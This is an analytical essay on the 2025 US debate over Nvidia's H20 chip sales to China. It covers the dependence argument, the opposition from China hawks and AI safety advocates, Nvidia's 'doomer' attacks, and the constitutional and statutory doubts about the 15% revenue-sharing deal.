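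The argument about developers is the most convincing part of the case. Rhodium, which doubted the strategy as a whole, agreed that CUDA was far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and that Chinese developers had strong reasons to stay with Nvidia for the time being. But Huang used a key figure loosely. In the Stratechery interview, he said that half of the world's AI researchers "are Chinese," and pointed out that many of them worked at American companies. On Nvidia's earnings call nine days later, he said that half were based in China. Only researchers who work in China depend on which chips Nvidia can sell there, and many of them could keep using CUDA for years on the Nvidia chips their employers already owned.

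An H20 sale takes revenue from Huawei only if Huawei has a chip to sell that customer. Rhodium reported that internal US government estimates put Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips at 200,000, while others expected 700,000 or more, counting parts that Huawei had obtained through front companies. Ascend chips and H20s differ in power, so the counts aren't strictly comparable, but even 700,000 is only slightly more than half of the 1.3 million H20s that IFP thought Chinese buyers had ordered by April. If Huawei could sell everything it made, most H20 sales would add to China's computing power and take very little revenue from Huawei.

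The supporters' better argument is that the sales could slow Huawei's progress after 2025. Engineers who work with Nvidia's chips aren't finding and fixing faults in Huawei's software, and investors may hesitate to fund new factories if Huawei's future customers seem likely to buy American chips. The first effect is probably real, but the second depends on investors who care mainly about profit, and Beijing had strategic reasons to support Huawei anyway.

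Huang told Stratechery that the ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the US perhaps $3 billion in taxes. The tax figure looks too high. Nvidia's gross margin that quarter, excluding the H20 write-down, was 71.3%, so $15 billion in sales would yield about $10.7 billion before research and other operating costs. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on that would be at most about $2.2 billion.

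He also spoke of a China market worth $50 billion a year. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the market would grow to that size. The H20 sales that Nvidia made or said it had lost totaled $7 billion to $8 billion a quarter, or roughly $30 billion a year.

Sales to China would have made Nvidia richer, but there is little sign that the ban was holding back its research. On the same call, Kress said that Nvidia expected its operating expenses, which include research, to grow by about 35% that year despite the loss of China. Nvidia had also returned $14.3 billion to shareholders in a single quarter, almost as much as all the sales that Huang said it had lost.

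Ranking the H20 as Nvidia's "fourth best" chip shows how much the US was keeping back, but China's gain depended on what Chinese buyers could get instead and how they would use the H20. Rhodium argued that China's more pressing shortage was of computing power for inference, where the H20 was strongest. China needed that power to deploy AI across its factories and the rest of its economy, and a large number of modest chips would help a great deal with that.

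Officials also disagreed about how good the chip was. Bessent said the US could sell the H20 because Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip." Lutnick wanted to sell China something better than it could make, so that it would keep buying. Both could be right if Huawei matched the H20's hardware but not Nvidia's software, or if it made good chips in small numbers. In the second case, though, the sales would ease a shortage that Chinese companies could not ease themselves. By August, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Bessent was saying the H20 posed no national security issue. Two months earlier, he had cited the restriction to Congress as evidence of toughness.

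### Could the dependence last?

To keep Chinese companies dependent, Washington would have to allow Nvidia chips that stayed clearly better than Huawei's. Rhodium called this a "sliding scale," with the US permitting stronger American chips as Huawei improved. But such a policy would reward Chinese companies for supporting Huawei, even if they preferred Nvidia, because every advance by Huawei would give Washington a reason to let them buy a better Nvidia chip.

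Buyers would also have to trust the supply, which Washington had cut off in April without a grace period. When journalists asked Huang whether China's military would use his chips, he said it would not rely on them because the supply "could be limited at any time," The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* reported. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese cloud company, though less strongly, since a company can accept more risk than an army.

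Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's would also have to stay difficult. Huawei was reportedly working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips. It had done something similar with phones. Its operating system first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to write new versions, and in 2024 Huawei released a system that no longer needed Android. Rhodium thought that doing the same with AI chips would be technically hard, but that Huawei, Beijing and Chinese developers all had reasons to help it succeed.

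Finally, Beijing would have to let the buyers decide. It already had ways to interfere, including 2024 energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, though it may not have enforced them.

A buyer set on self-reliance can use Nvidia's chips for years while preparing to do without them. Selling might still delay Huawei, and a delay of several years could be valuable in a fast-moving field. But China would have the computing power in the meantime, and the US could use China's dependence as leverage only by threatening to cut off supply, which would push Chinese buyers toward Huawei. In August the House China committee accepted part of the dependence argument but proposed pairing sales with a cap on China's total computing power.

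Lutnick's explanation made the strategy harder to carry out. Talk of addiction is especially offensive in China, where people remember the 19th-century British opium trade and the wars Britain fought over it. Some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks "insulting," according to a Financial Times report summarized by OODA Loop, and Beijing stepped up its efforts to turn companies away from the H20. By December, after Trump had approved the much stronger H200, Sacks was publicly unsure that the approach would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

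## China hawks and AI safety advocates join in opposition

The two camps were working together before Washington restricted the H20. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger chip controls in an op-ed he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, according to *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. When the administration agreed in July to allow H20 sales to China again, people from both camps tried to get the decision reversed.

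John Moolenaar, who chaired the House China committee, was the leading Republican opponent in Congress. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted American buyers to have priority in buying advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as stopping illegal shipments and diversion. It would not have blocked sales the government had licensed.

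Outside Congress, the main organizer was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit led by Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army. ARI describes its work as public-interest advocacy on emerging technologies. IFP, which published *The H20 Problem* in April, works on innovation policy. Both work on policy for advanced AI, but neither presents itself mainly as an AI safety group. Anthropic does, and it also sells some of the most capable models in the world.

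In an April letter to the Commerce Department, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) had already argued that the H20's strength at inference would help Chinese companies build better models as well as run them. Anthropic had made the same argument in March.

### The July letters

Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick on July 18, four days after Nvidia's announcement. He said the April ban had been right and asked for a briefing on how the department would handle Nvidia's applications, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). He also said the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese companies could buy at home in large numbers, which it far surpassed. Supporters of the sales kept comparing it with Nvidia's better chips.

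But he also relied on two shaky claims from the spring: that H20s had been instrumental in building DeepSeek's R1, and that Tencent had trained a large model on an illegal H20 supercomputer.

Moolenaar proposed allowing sales up to a "floating technical benchmark" just above the best chips China could make for itself, much like the "sliding scale" Rhodium described. American companies could then keep taking customers from Chinese chipmakers without adding much to China's AI development. Lutnick had also said he wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build, so the two men disagreed partly about how large a step the H20 was.

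On July 28, Lutnick received three more letters. ARI organized the most prominent one, which MacKenzie announced for the group in *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*. Its 20 signatories included three former National Security Council officials: Pottinger, Liza Tobin, and David Feith, whom Trump had dismissed in April. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, also signed, as did analysts from the Hudson Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two think tanks that favor a hard line on China. So did Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, a conservative economic policy group. Carson signed for ARI and Tim Fist for IFP, but nobody signed for Anthropic or any other AI developer.

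In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the signatories made four claims:

- **The H20 is a powerful chip.** They wrote that it outperforms the H100 at inference and cited IFP's paper, again without the condition that the chip serves only a few users at once.
- **Chips for China mean fewer for the US.** The H20 shares components and production facilities with Blackwell, which was reportedly sold out until late 2025.
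- **China's military will use the chips.** Under a policy called Military-Civil Fusion, Beijing adapts commercial technology for military purposes. The signatories quoted a US official's statement that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations.
- **The reversal weakens export controls in general.** Allies would be confused, and Beijing might be emboldened to ask for more.

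Nvidia disputed the claim about supply, saying in September that selling the H20 had "no impact" on its ability to supply other products, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025). Nvidia had already written off billions of dollars' worth of H20s and parts, and selling those did not reduce the supply for American customers. But any new H20s would need factory and packaging capacity that Nvidia could use for other chips, so the signatories had a good point about future production for as long as capacity was scarce.

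The signatories' military claim was mostly a forecast. They had evidence that DeepSeek helped China's military, but they gave no example of the military using an H20. Their warning about precedent looks better in hindsight, because Trump approved the much stronger H200 less than five months later. But his approval doesn't show that Beijing had pressed for the H200, and Beijing later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

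The letter did not mention the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Its closing lines called the issue a matter of national security, not trade. The organizers were addressing a Republican Commerce Secretary, and they put the whole argument in terms a China hawk would accept.

Nvidia called the criticism "misguided and inconsistent with the Administration's AI Action Plan," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025). The company said that the H20 would not enhance anyone's military capabilities and that the administration had "full visibility and authority" over every transaction. This response addresses concerns about who buys the chips, but does much less to address what a Chinese company later does with them or with a model trained on them. The Action Plan, which the White House had published days earlier,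 called for both American leadership and keeping adversaries from exploiting American innovations, so both sides could cite it.

Five Democratic senators did cite it against the sales in their own letter of July 28. They were Chuck Schumer, the minority leader, and Mark Warner, Jack Reed, Chris Coons and Elizabeth Warren, each the senior Democrat on a committee or subcommittee that deals with intelligence, defense or banking. According to *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025), from Warner's office, they accepted that the H20 and AMD's MI308 were different from the most advanced chips but said that both gave China something its own chips could not. They also objected that the administration had traded away a security control without consulting Congress. In the House, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks made a similar complaint the same day, according to the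 House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025).

In January, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote jointly to ask for controls on the H20. In July they wrote separately, ten days apart. The Democrats attacked the president's handling of the trade talks, while Moolenaar praised the April ban and urged Commerce to stand by it. They still wanted the same result, but the decision was now Trump's, which probably made it harder for a Republican chairman to sign a Democratic letter.

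### Why the hawks opposed the sales

The hawks believe AI will decide much of the military and economic competition between the US and China. They argue that Chinese developers have plenty of talent but lack computing power because Chinese factories can't make enough good chips, so American chip sales relieve their worst shortage. And because the Chinese state can direct private companies to help its military, they say Washington can't safely treat a sale to Alibaba or Tencent as purely commercial.

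Pottinger made the military case against the H200 sales most fully when he testified to Congress in January 2026. He said the chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization," citing nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones, biological warfare and influence operations, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

A problem with this argument is that an army may not need many chips. If China's military wants a few thousand H20s to run software for drones or logistics, it can probably smuggle them in or take them from Chinese companies that already have them. Export controls are much better at limiting the supply of the hundreds of thousands of chips needed to train leading models and run them for millions of users. So the hawks have a stronger case when they argue that sales would help Chinese companies make better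 AI, which the military could then adapt, than when they argue that the chips themselves would end up in weapons.

Some hawks also doubted the commercial case for the sales. Cass said American business leaders had believed for years that transferring technology would win them a lasting place in China, but Chinese companies had discarded them once they had alternatives. In August, Pottinger and Tobin wrote to The Wall Street Journal that the H20 controls had seemed to be working until Huang lobbied for their reversal. Aaron Ginn, who supported the sales, replied that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s to China since the ban. That is a weak rebuttal, because the controls were meant to stop shipments. A reader posted Ginn's reply under Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*.

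### Why AI safety advocates opposed the sales

Safety advocates worry that developers will build AI systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make them reliably safe. A developer with a close rival has a strong reason to skip precautions. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* connected this worry to chips. It argued that if the US had a clear lead, its developers could use part of it for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, before building truly powerful systems. Amodei thought well-enforced chip controls could provide a lead of one or two years, and that this might be enough time for that work.

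The plan depends on American companies slowing down when the time comes. Export controls don't require them to, and they compete with each other as well as with China. A lead over DeepSeek doesn't help much if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are only weeks apart. Chip controls are at best one part of this strategy, and the rest would have to come from domestic rules or an agreement among the companies.

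Other advocates focus on the number of developers, because each additional company that can build the most advanced systems could make a catastrophic mistake or have its model stolen. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a post on the newsletter Silicon Ranch, compares limiting that number to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, which makes the world safer even if the countries that already have them still disagree about much else. The post acknowledges that people may agree that few should hold such power and still disagree about who should hold it.

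Chips suit such a limit because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas ideas about how to train models spread quickly. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Chhabra (2025) also criticized the Biden administration for acting too slowly. He had experience in both camps, having worked on technology policy as part of that administration's National Security Council staff.

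Finally, some advocates hope that the US and China will agree to limit or pause the development of dangerous AI. China would have more reason to sign if it were behind and short of chips, and the US could offer chips in return. If Washington sells them first, it gives up that leverage for nothing. Arms control negotiators refuse to disarm before a treaty is signed for the same reason. Chatham House's commentary is more doubtful about using chips this way, since controls on hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. The US also has this leverage only while Chinese companies are short of good chips, and Huawei is working to end that shortage.

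In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had supported measures that "preserve optionality," such as transparency laws and chip controls, because more ambitious policies had little chance of passing. He said these measures were not enough.

### One demand from different premises

In public, Anthropic mostly used the hawks' arguments. After Trump approved the H200, Amodei told an interviewer in Davos that the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). He may have been sincere, since he had long argued that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI risk, also held both views. In *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he warned of damage to American national security and,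 separately, to humanity's chances of surviving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The two groups' premises led to the same demand on the H20, but they would lead to different demands in other circumstances. If China offered a verifiable agreement to stop training the most dangerous systems in exchange for chips, many safety advocates would want to accept. A hawk who sees China as a lasting adversary would still consider the chips a threat, whatever China had signed. There was a hint of this conflict in the letters of July 28, where the Democrats condemned any use of chip controls as a bargaining chip. A safety advocate might answer that trading chips for a treaty is very different from trading them for magnets, but would still be treating the controls as negotiable.

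The hawks and the safety advocates also had different reasons to care where the chips went. ARI's letter complained that every H20 used up resources that could have gone to American developers. That is a serious loss if the goal is to beat China, but more chips for the leading American companies could make things worse for anyone trying to gain time before superintelligence is built. ARI kept using the scarcity argument. In September, Carson endorsed Banks's GAIN AI Act, a proposal to put American buyers first, because it would speed up American research and growth.

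Moolenaar's floating benchmark would have been another source of disagreement. It would preserve a gap between the two countries while both acquired more computing power every year. That would satisfy people who care about relative strength but do little for those who think AI becomes dangerous when it passes some absolute level of ability.

None of these situations arose in 2025. The administration was offering to sell chips without a safety agreement, so the two camps could cooperate without first agreeing on the purpose of the American lead.

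### The "doomer" charge

Nvidia began publicly attacking its opponents in the spring. Anthropic had called for tighter controls and described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them with live lobsters. In response, an Nvidia spokesperson told Anthropic to stop telling "tall tales," Fortune reported. Nvidia argued that large, heavy and sensitive electronics aren't transported that way.

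In September, as Congress considered Banks's proposal, Nvidia said that the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era limit on chip sales that the administration had rescinded in May, was "based on doomer science fiction." "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI could destroy humanity. Nvidia also accused unnamed pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply. A New York Times story, *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*, described a lobbying campaign that presented the Republican-sponsored proposal as a product of left-wing paranoia. The story traced the doomer label to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with donations and careers. Some of its members chose to work on the dangers of AI.

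Republican supporters of the proposal were shocked, according to the Times. Banks called it an "America First amendment" on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and said he couldn't see how anyone could oppose it.

Sacks made a broader version of the charge that fall. In October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it was frightening governments into adopting rules that would suit it (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In November he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. The first post was mainly about state AI laws and the second about public opinion, but both were aimed at people and donors on the safety side of the chip fight.

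Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the $1 billion figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with AI risk. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had both enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks thought. He added that a risk isn't less serious just because some rich people believe in it.

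The charge is partly true. A few donors did pay for much of the research on AI risk, and Open Philanthropy supported the founding of CSET, the Georgetown center that has studied chip controls since before the government adopted them. Critics on the other side of politics had noticed this too. An earlier article, debated on the effective altruism forum under the title *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, blamed the movement and institutions such as CSET and the RAND Corporation for hostility toward China. One forum member saw some merit in the argument but objected that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief and a main figure in the article, had done a great deal to speed up AI.

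The charge does not accurately describe who opposed the H20, though. Most of the signatories of ARI's letter had made their careers in defense, intelligence or China policy, and they would have had reasons to oppose the sales even if effective altruism had never existed. Moolenaar and Banks also saw China as a rival for reasons that did not depend on effective altruism. The opponents' funding also has no bearing on whether the H20 would help China, and Nvidia, with billions of dollars in sales at stake, had a much more direct interest in the answer.

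The blogger Scott Alexander disputed a claim that opponents of AI safety rules often make, that the rules would make America lose to China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued that safety rules would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, while chip exports could change the balance far more, according to the summary in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. Someone who opposed the rules out of concern about losing to China but supported chip sales was therefore being inconsistent. Sacks could answer that selling chips strengthens America by keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software, but he would then have to show that this dependence does help America.

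In July 2026, Huang was still warning Washington not to let "science fiction" fears guide its AI policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). By then Sacks had left as AI czar to join a council of science advisers, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the people who wanted to speed up AI as losing influence in the administration.

### Doubts among safety researchers

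Some people who worried about AI did not want to keep chips from China. In May 2025, Mowshowitz attacked the administration in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025) for giving away America's advantage in computing power. He wrote that if it was going to put winning the race first, it should at least try to win. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked in the comments why someone who thought the race was a mistake should help anyone run it better. He suspected that doing so was "exactly the opposite" of what would encourage international cooperation. Another reader defended Mowshowitz, saying he opposed the race but was trying to show that even its supporters should favor controls.

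Thane Ruthenis, also commenting on the post, went further than Ngo and welcomed American mistakes that deprived American AI companies of chips, energy or talent. He considered those companies the main drivers of the race. He thought Chinese companies preferred to follow and were less likely to use extra chips to rush toward superintelligence. A commenter called sanxiyn disagreed, pointing to DeepSeek's original work on model design and its founder's stated wish to overcome China's reluctance to innovate. Ruthenis conceded that if the US ever recognized the danger of such research, it could ban it more easily if the West controlled the chip supply, but he would still have given up that advantage to gain a few more years.

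The exchange was about the Diffusion Rule, but Ruthenis's argument can also apply to the H20. It supports the sales only if they slow American developers more than they speed up Chinese ones. That is doubtful because American companies could buy better chips than the H20, and the first shipments would come from stock that Nvidia had made for China.

The policy researcher Zilan Qian objected to safety advocates calling chip controls "AI safety". She argued that this makes it harder for Americans to work with Chinese researchers, who see the controls as meant to hold their country back. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to her, agreed that Americans had been naive to expect Chinese colleagues to help, but argued that different organizations could handle controls and cooperation, and that Chinese companies and officials had their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. It also expressed doubt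 that current Chinese models were dangerous enough to justify all the restrictions, and suggested withholding chips while giving Chinese companies broad access to American cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. The US could cut off that access later, which it can't do with chips it has already shipped.

The most serious worry is that the controls intensify the race. They signal to Beijing that Washington wants to keep China behind, and they give Chinese companies a reason to build a separate chip industry that Washington can't influence. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that a general concern about the misuse of AI turned, around 2022, into a campaign to slow down one country. This may well be a fair criticism of the original decision to impose controls, but it is a weaker argument for lifting them in 2025, after they had already done much of their diplomatic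 damage. The administration also asked for nothing on AI safety when it relaxed the H20 restriction.

Some people doubted that the stakes were as high as the opponents believed. After Trump approved the H200, Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler wrote that people whose judgment he respected thought the decision was very bad for humanity, but that their arguments didn't make sense to him. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that the critics' case depended on superintelligence arriving soon, and that AI progress had plateaued. Rapid advances in 2026 showed that it had not. The argument also did not apply to most of the hawks, whose objections would have held even if AI had stopped improving, because a country can use its existing models for surveillance, hacking and war.

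## August 2025: a license in return for 15% of revenue

The July letters did not change the administration's mind. On August 6, Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House, and two days later the Commerce Department began issuing licenses for the H20. In return, Nvidia would give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would give the same share of its MI308 revenue there, as Lowenkron and Sasso reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025), citing a person familiar with the deal.

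Trump confirmed the arrangement on August 11. He said he had first asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). Trump also said that Huang asked for permission to sell the H20, and that Trump replied that Nvidia should pay the country something "because I'm giving you a release," according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

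It doesn't fit easily with Nvidia's announcement in July that officials had already assured the company it would get the licenses. According to *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), semiconductor researcher Ray Wang thought the 15% was an add-on to a decision that came out of the trade talks. That seems right, because the administration promised the licenses without publicly naming a price, and Trump added one before the department issued them.

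Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news, one official told Export Compliance Daily. An official also said that the licenses themselves did not list the payment as a condition.

The 15% applied to revenue, so if the H20 earned Nvidia's usual gross margin of a little over 70%, the government would have taken about a fifth of the gross profit. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" allowed. The government's share of those sales would have been $300 million to $750 million.

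### The Constitution's ban on export taxes

Article I, section 9 of the Constitution reads, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." According to Fortune (2025), the southern states, which depended on crop exports, fought for this ban at the 1787 convention, while Alexander Hamilton wanted the government to be able to tax exports.

The Supreme Court enforced the clause twice in the 1990s. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a federal tax on insurance premiums as applied to policies covering goods on their way abroad. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports that came to 0.125% of the cargo's value. The government had defended the charge as a user fee. The Court agreed that the government may charge exporters for services, but held that the charge must fairly match the services, and that a cargo's value is a poor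 measure of how much a ship uses a harbor.

Trump's 15% charge was 120 times the rate in *U.S. Shoe* and, like that charge, depended on the value of the goods. Erik Jensen, a law professor who has studied the clause, told Fortune he could not see how anyone could call it a user fee. He knew of no precedent for it in American history.

Clark Packard, a trade analyst, suggested that the government might rely on *Peck & Co. v. Lowe*, a 1918 case in which the Court allowed a general income tax to apply to export income because the tax treated it like any other income. Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied in an essay for the Cato Institute that the 15% was far from a general tax, because it applied to two companies' sales of particular chips to one country.

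The government had a better defense against the constitutional objection, which most of the news coverage led with. The H20 is made in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships many of its products from warehouses in Hong Kong, so an H20 bound for Shanghai may never be "exported from any State." Another Cato Institute commentary accepted that this weakens the constitutional case. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, noted that some courts have read the clause this narrowly and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the point.

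Even if the clause doesn't apply, the president needs authority to raise the money. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise revenue. Dong, a lawyer at the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argued that Trump had described a charge that raises revenue when he asked Nvidia to "pay us as a country something."

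### The ban on license fees

A simpler problem is that ECRA says "no fee may be charged in connection with" a license application, and this ban applies wherever the chips come from.

The government could reply that Congress only meant to stop BIS from charging for paperwork. On that reading, a share of later sales is different, because Nvidia could get a license and owe nothing if no one bought the chips. The argument has some merit, but "in connection with" is broad language, and it would be strange for Congress to forbid a $100 filing fee while allowing a 15% cut of every sale. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at Commerce under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process."

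This looks like the strongest of the legal objections, because it doesn't depend on a theory about Taiwan or a new ruling on what counts as a tax.

### Was the payment voluntary?

The administration could also point out that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to the payments. A company may give money to the Treasury, and a gift is neither a tax nor a fee.

Trump's account suggests that Nvidia would not have got its licenses if Huang had refused. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that the deal had "the smell of a governmental shakedown," since the alternative was a ban on all the sales.

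Talley also gave the best argument for allowing the levy. Economically, banning an export is like taxing it at an infinite rate, so a 15% levy is milder than the ban it replaced. By this reasoning, if the government may forbid the sale outright, it should also be able to allow the sale for a price.

The power to forbid exports is separate from the power to charge for them. Congress let the executive restrict exports for security and foreign policy reasons, and in the same law it prohibited fees for licenses. A government that could sell exemptions would also have a reason to impose restrictions it didn't need. Somin added that if agreement were enough to make an illegal tax legal, officials could charge people extra for protection by the army or the police, and almost everyone would "agree" to pay.

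Calling the deal voluntary raises a further problem. If the payment was a condition of the licenses, it looks very much like the fee that ECRA bans. If it was not, Nvidia could have used the licenses without paying, and the government would have had no obvious legal way to collect. A signed contract might have provided one, but neither side published such a contract.

### Who could have sued

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with "standing," meaning someone who has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury that the challenged action causes and a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD were the obvious candidates to sue, but they could have lost their licenses by doing so, and Somin thought they might also fear other retaliation from the White House. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, expected other exporters to sue eventually if such fees became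 routine.

Dong argued that many others could sue:

- **Rival chipmakers in China**, such as Huawei and Cambricon, which would lose sales to Nvidia.
- **Cloud companies** that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who might buy H20s instead.
- **AI developers** such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would get more chips.
- **Chip buyers outside China**, who might face higher prices or longer waits.
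- **Chinese buyers**, if Nvidia passed the charge on to them.
- **States that tax Nvidia's profits**, which the payment would reduce.

The chip sales, rather than the payment, would have hurt most of these plaintiffs, including Huawei and OpenAI. Dong argues that they could still challenge the payment because Trump would not have allowed the sales without it. That argument doesn't fully work, because officials had promised the licenses in July, before anyone mentioned 15% in public. A court might also strike down the payment but leave the administration free to issue the same licenses without charge, so OpenAI might gain very little from winning.

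The Chinese buyers and the states don't have this problem, because the payment itself would cost them money. But the buyers would almost certainly rather pay than risk losing their supply, and the states stood to lose very little. Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of H20s under the licenses, so its 15% payment would have been about $9 million. Even if California could have taxed the full $9 million at its 8.84% corporate rate, it would have lost less than $800,000.

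A plaintiff with standing would then have had to get past ECRA's limits on court review. Dong thought this was possible, because judges can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency broke a clear and specific prohibition. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not identify such a prohibition, but the fee ban is one.

Geoffrey Gertz, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, predicted in August that there was "a very good chance all of this gets struck down in the courts." In late January 2026, Dong was still urging someone to bring a case. A court had little to strike down, because no requirement had been published and no payment was known.

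### Following the money

Nvidia never told its investors that it had agreed to pay. On August 27, Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it. Some Chinese customers had licenses by then, but Nvidia had not shipped them any H20s. In its quarterly report that day, Nvidia warned that any request for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement.

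By November 19, there had been about $50 million in sales. Nvidia now wrote that officials expected "15% or more," but there was still no regulation. It discussed what might happen if the government "implements a regulation requiring us to pay," and said it might not be able to pass the cost on to customers. This wording suggests that Nvidia was not already paying under a binding agreement.

The last of these accounts, Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* from February 2026, puts total H20 revenue under the licenses at about $60 million and does not mention the 15%. Nvidia could have paid the 15% without reporting it, because $9 million would be about 0.004% of its $215.9 billion in revenue that year, far too little for investors to care about. Still, Nvidia reported no payment in any of these accounts, so the 15% most likely remained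 an expectation.

The administration seems never to have published a rule for the H20 share. When it set a 25% share for the H200, it collected the money as an import tariff, which gave the charge at least some statutory basis.

Trump announced the 15% payment, but his government never wrote it into a regulation, and Nvidia may never have paid it. Part of the reason is that Nvidia sold so few H20s, since Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy them. In August, though, reporters wrote that the companies had agreed to pay, and critics attacked the payment as an export tax.

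### A price on security

Opponents of the sales objected mainly to the government selling permission to export a sensitive chip, and worried less about whether the payment was legal. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said that "by putting a price on our security concerns ..." that American security is negotiable. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, was milder. He said he was "concerned" and had "questions" about the legal basis, and warned against a precedent that would give the government a reason to license technology that improves China's AI.

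Gertz objected that if selling the H20 is a security risk, the US shouldn't sell it, and if it isn't, there is no reason to penalize the sale (quoted in Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*).

The administration took the second option. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had it in a "different form." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House said the deal raised no security concerns because the chips were less advanced. This argument responded directly to the charge of selling out security, but it made the payment harder to defend. The government could restrict the H20 only for security or foreign policy reasons. Somin argued that if those reasons no longer applied, the government was using an imaginary threat as a pretext for an illegal tax.

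Gertz's dilemma leaves out a middle position, in which the H20 poses a modest risk that the US might accept in return for something, as governments often do. But money for the Treasury is an odd thing to take in return, because it doesn't reduce the risk. A limit on the number of chips would reduce it, and checks on how buyers use them might too. Derek Scissors, a China expert at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compared giving up security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget.

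Harrell worried that agencies might approve harmful exports "because they want the cash." This concern is more convincing as a point about politics than about the budget. Forecasts put Nvidia's and AMD's combined sales in China at more than $25 billion, and 15% of $25 billion is $3.75 billion, less than 0.1% of annual federal revenue. But a president who likes to announce deals could tell voters that he had made Nvidia pay, even if the government received little money.

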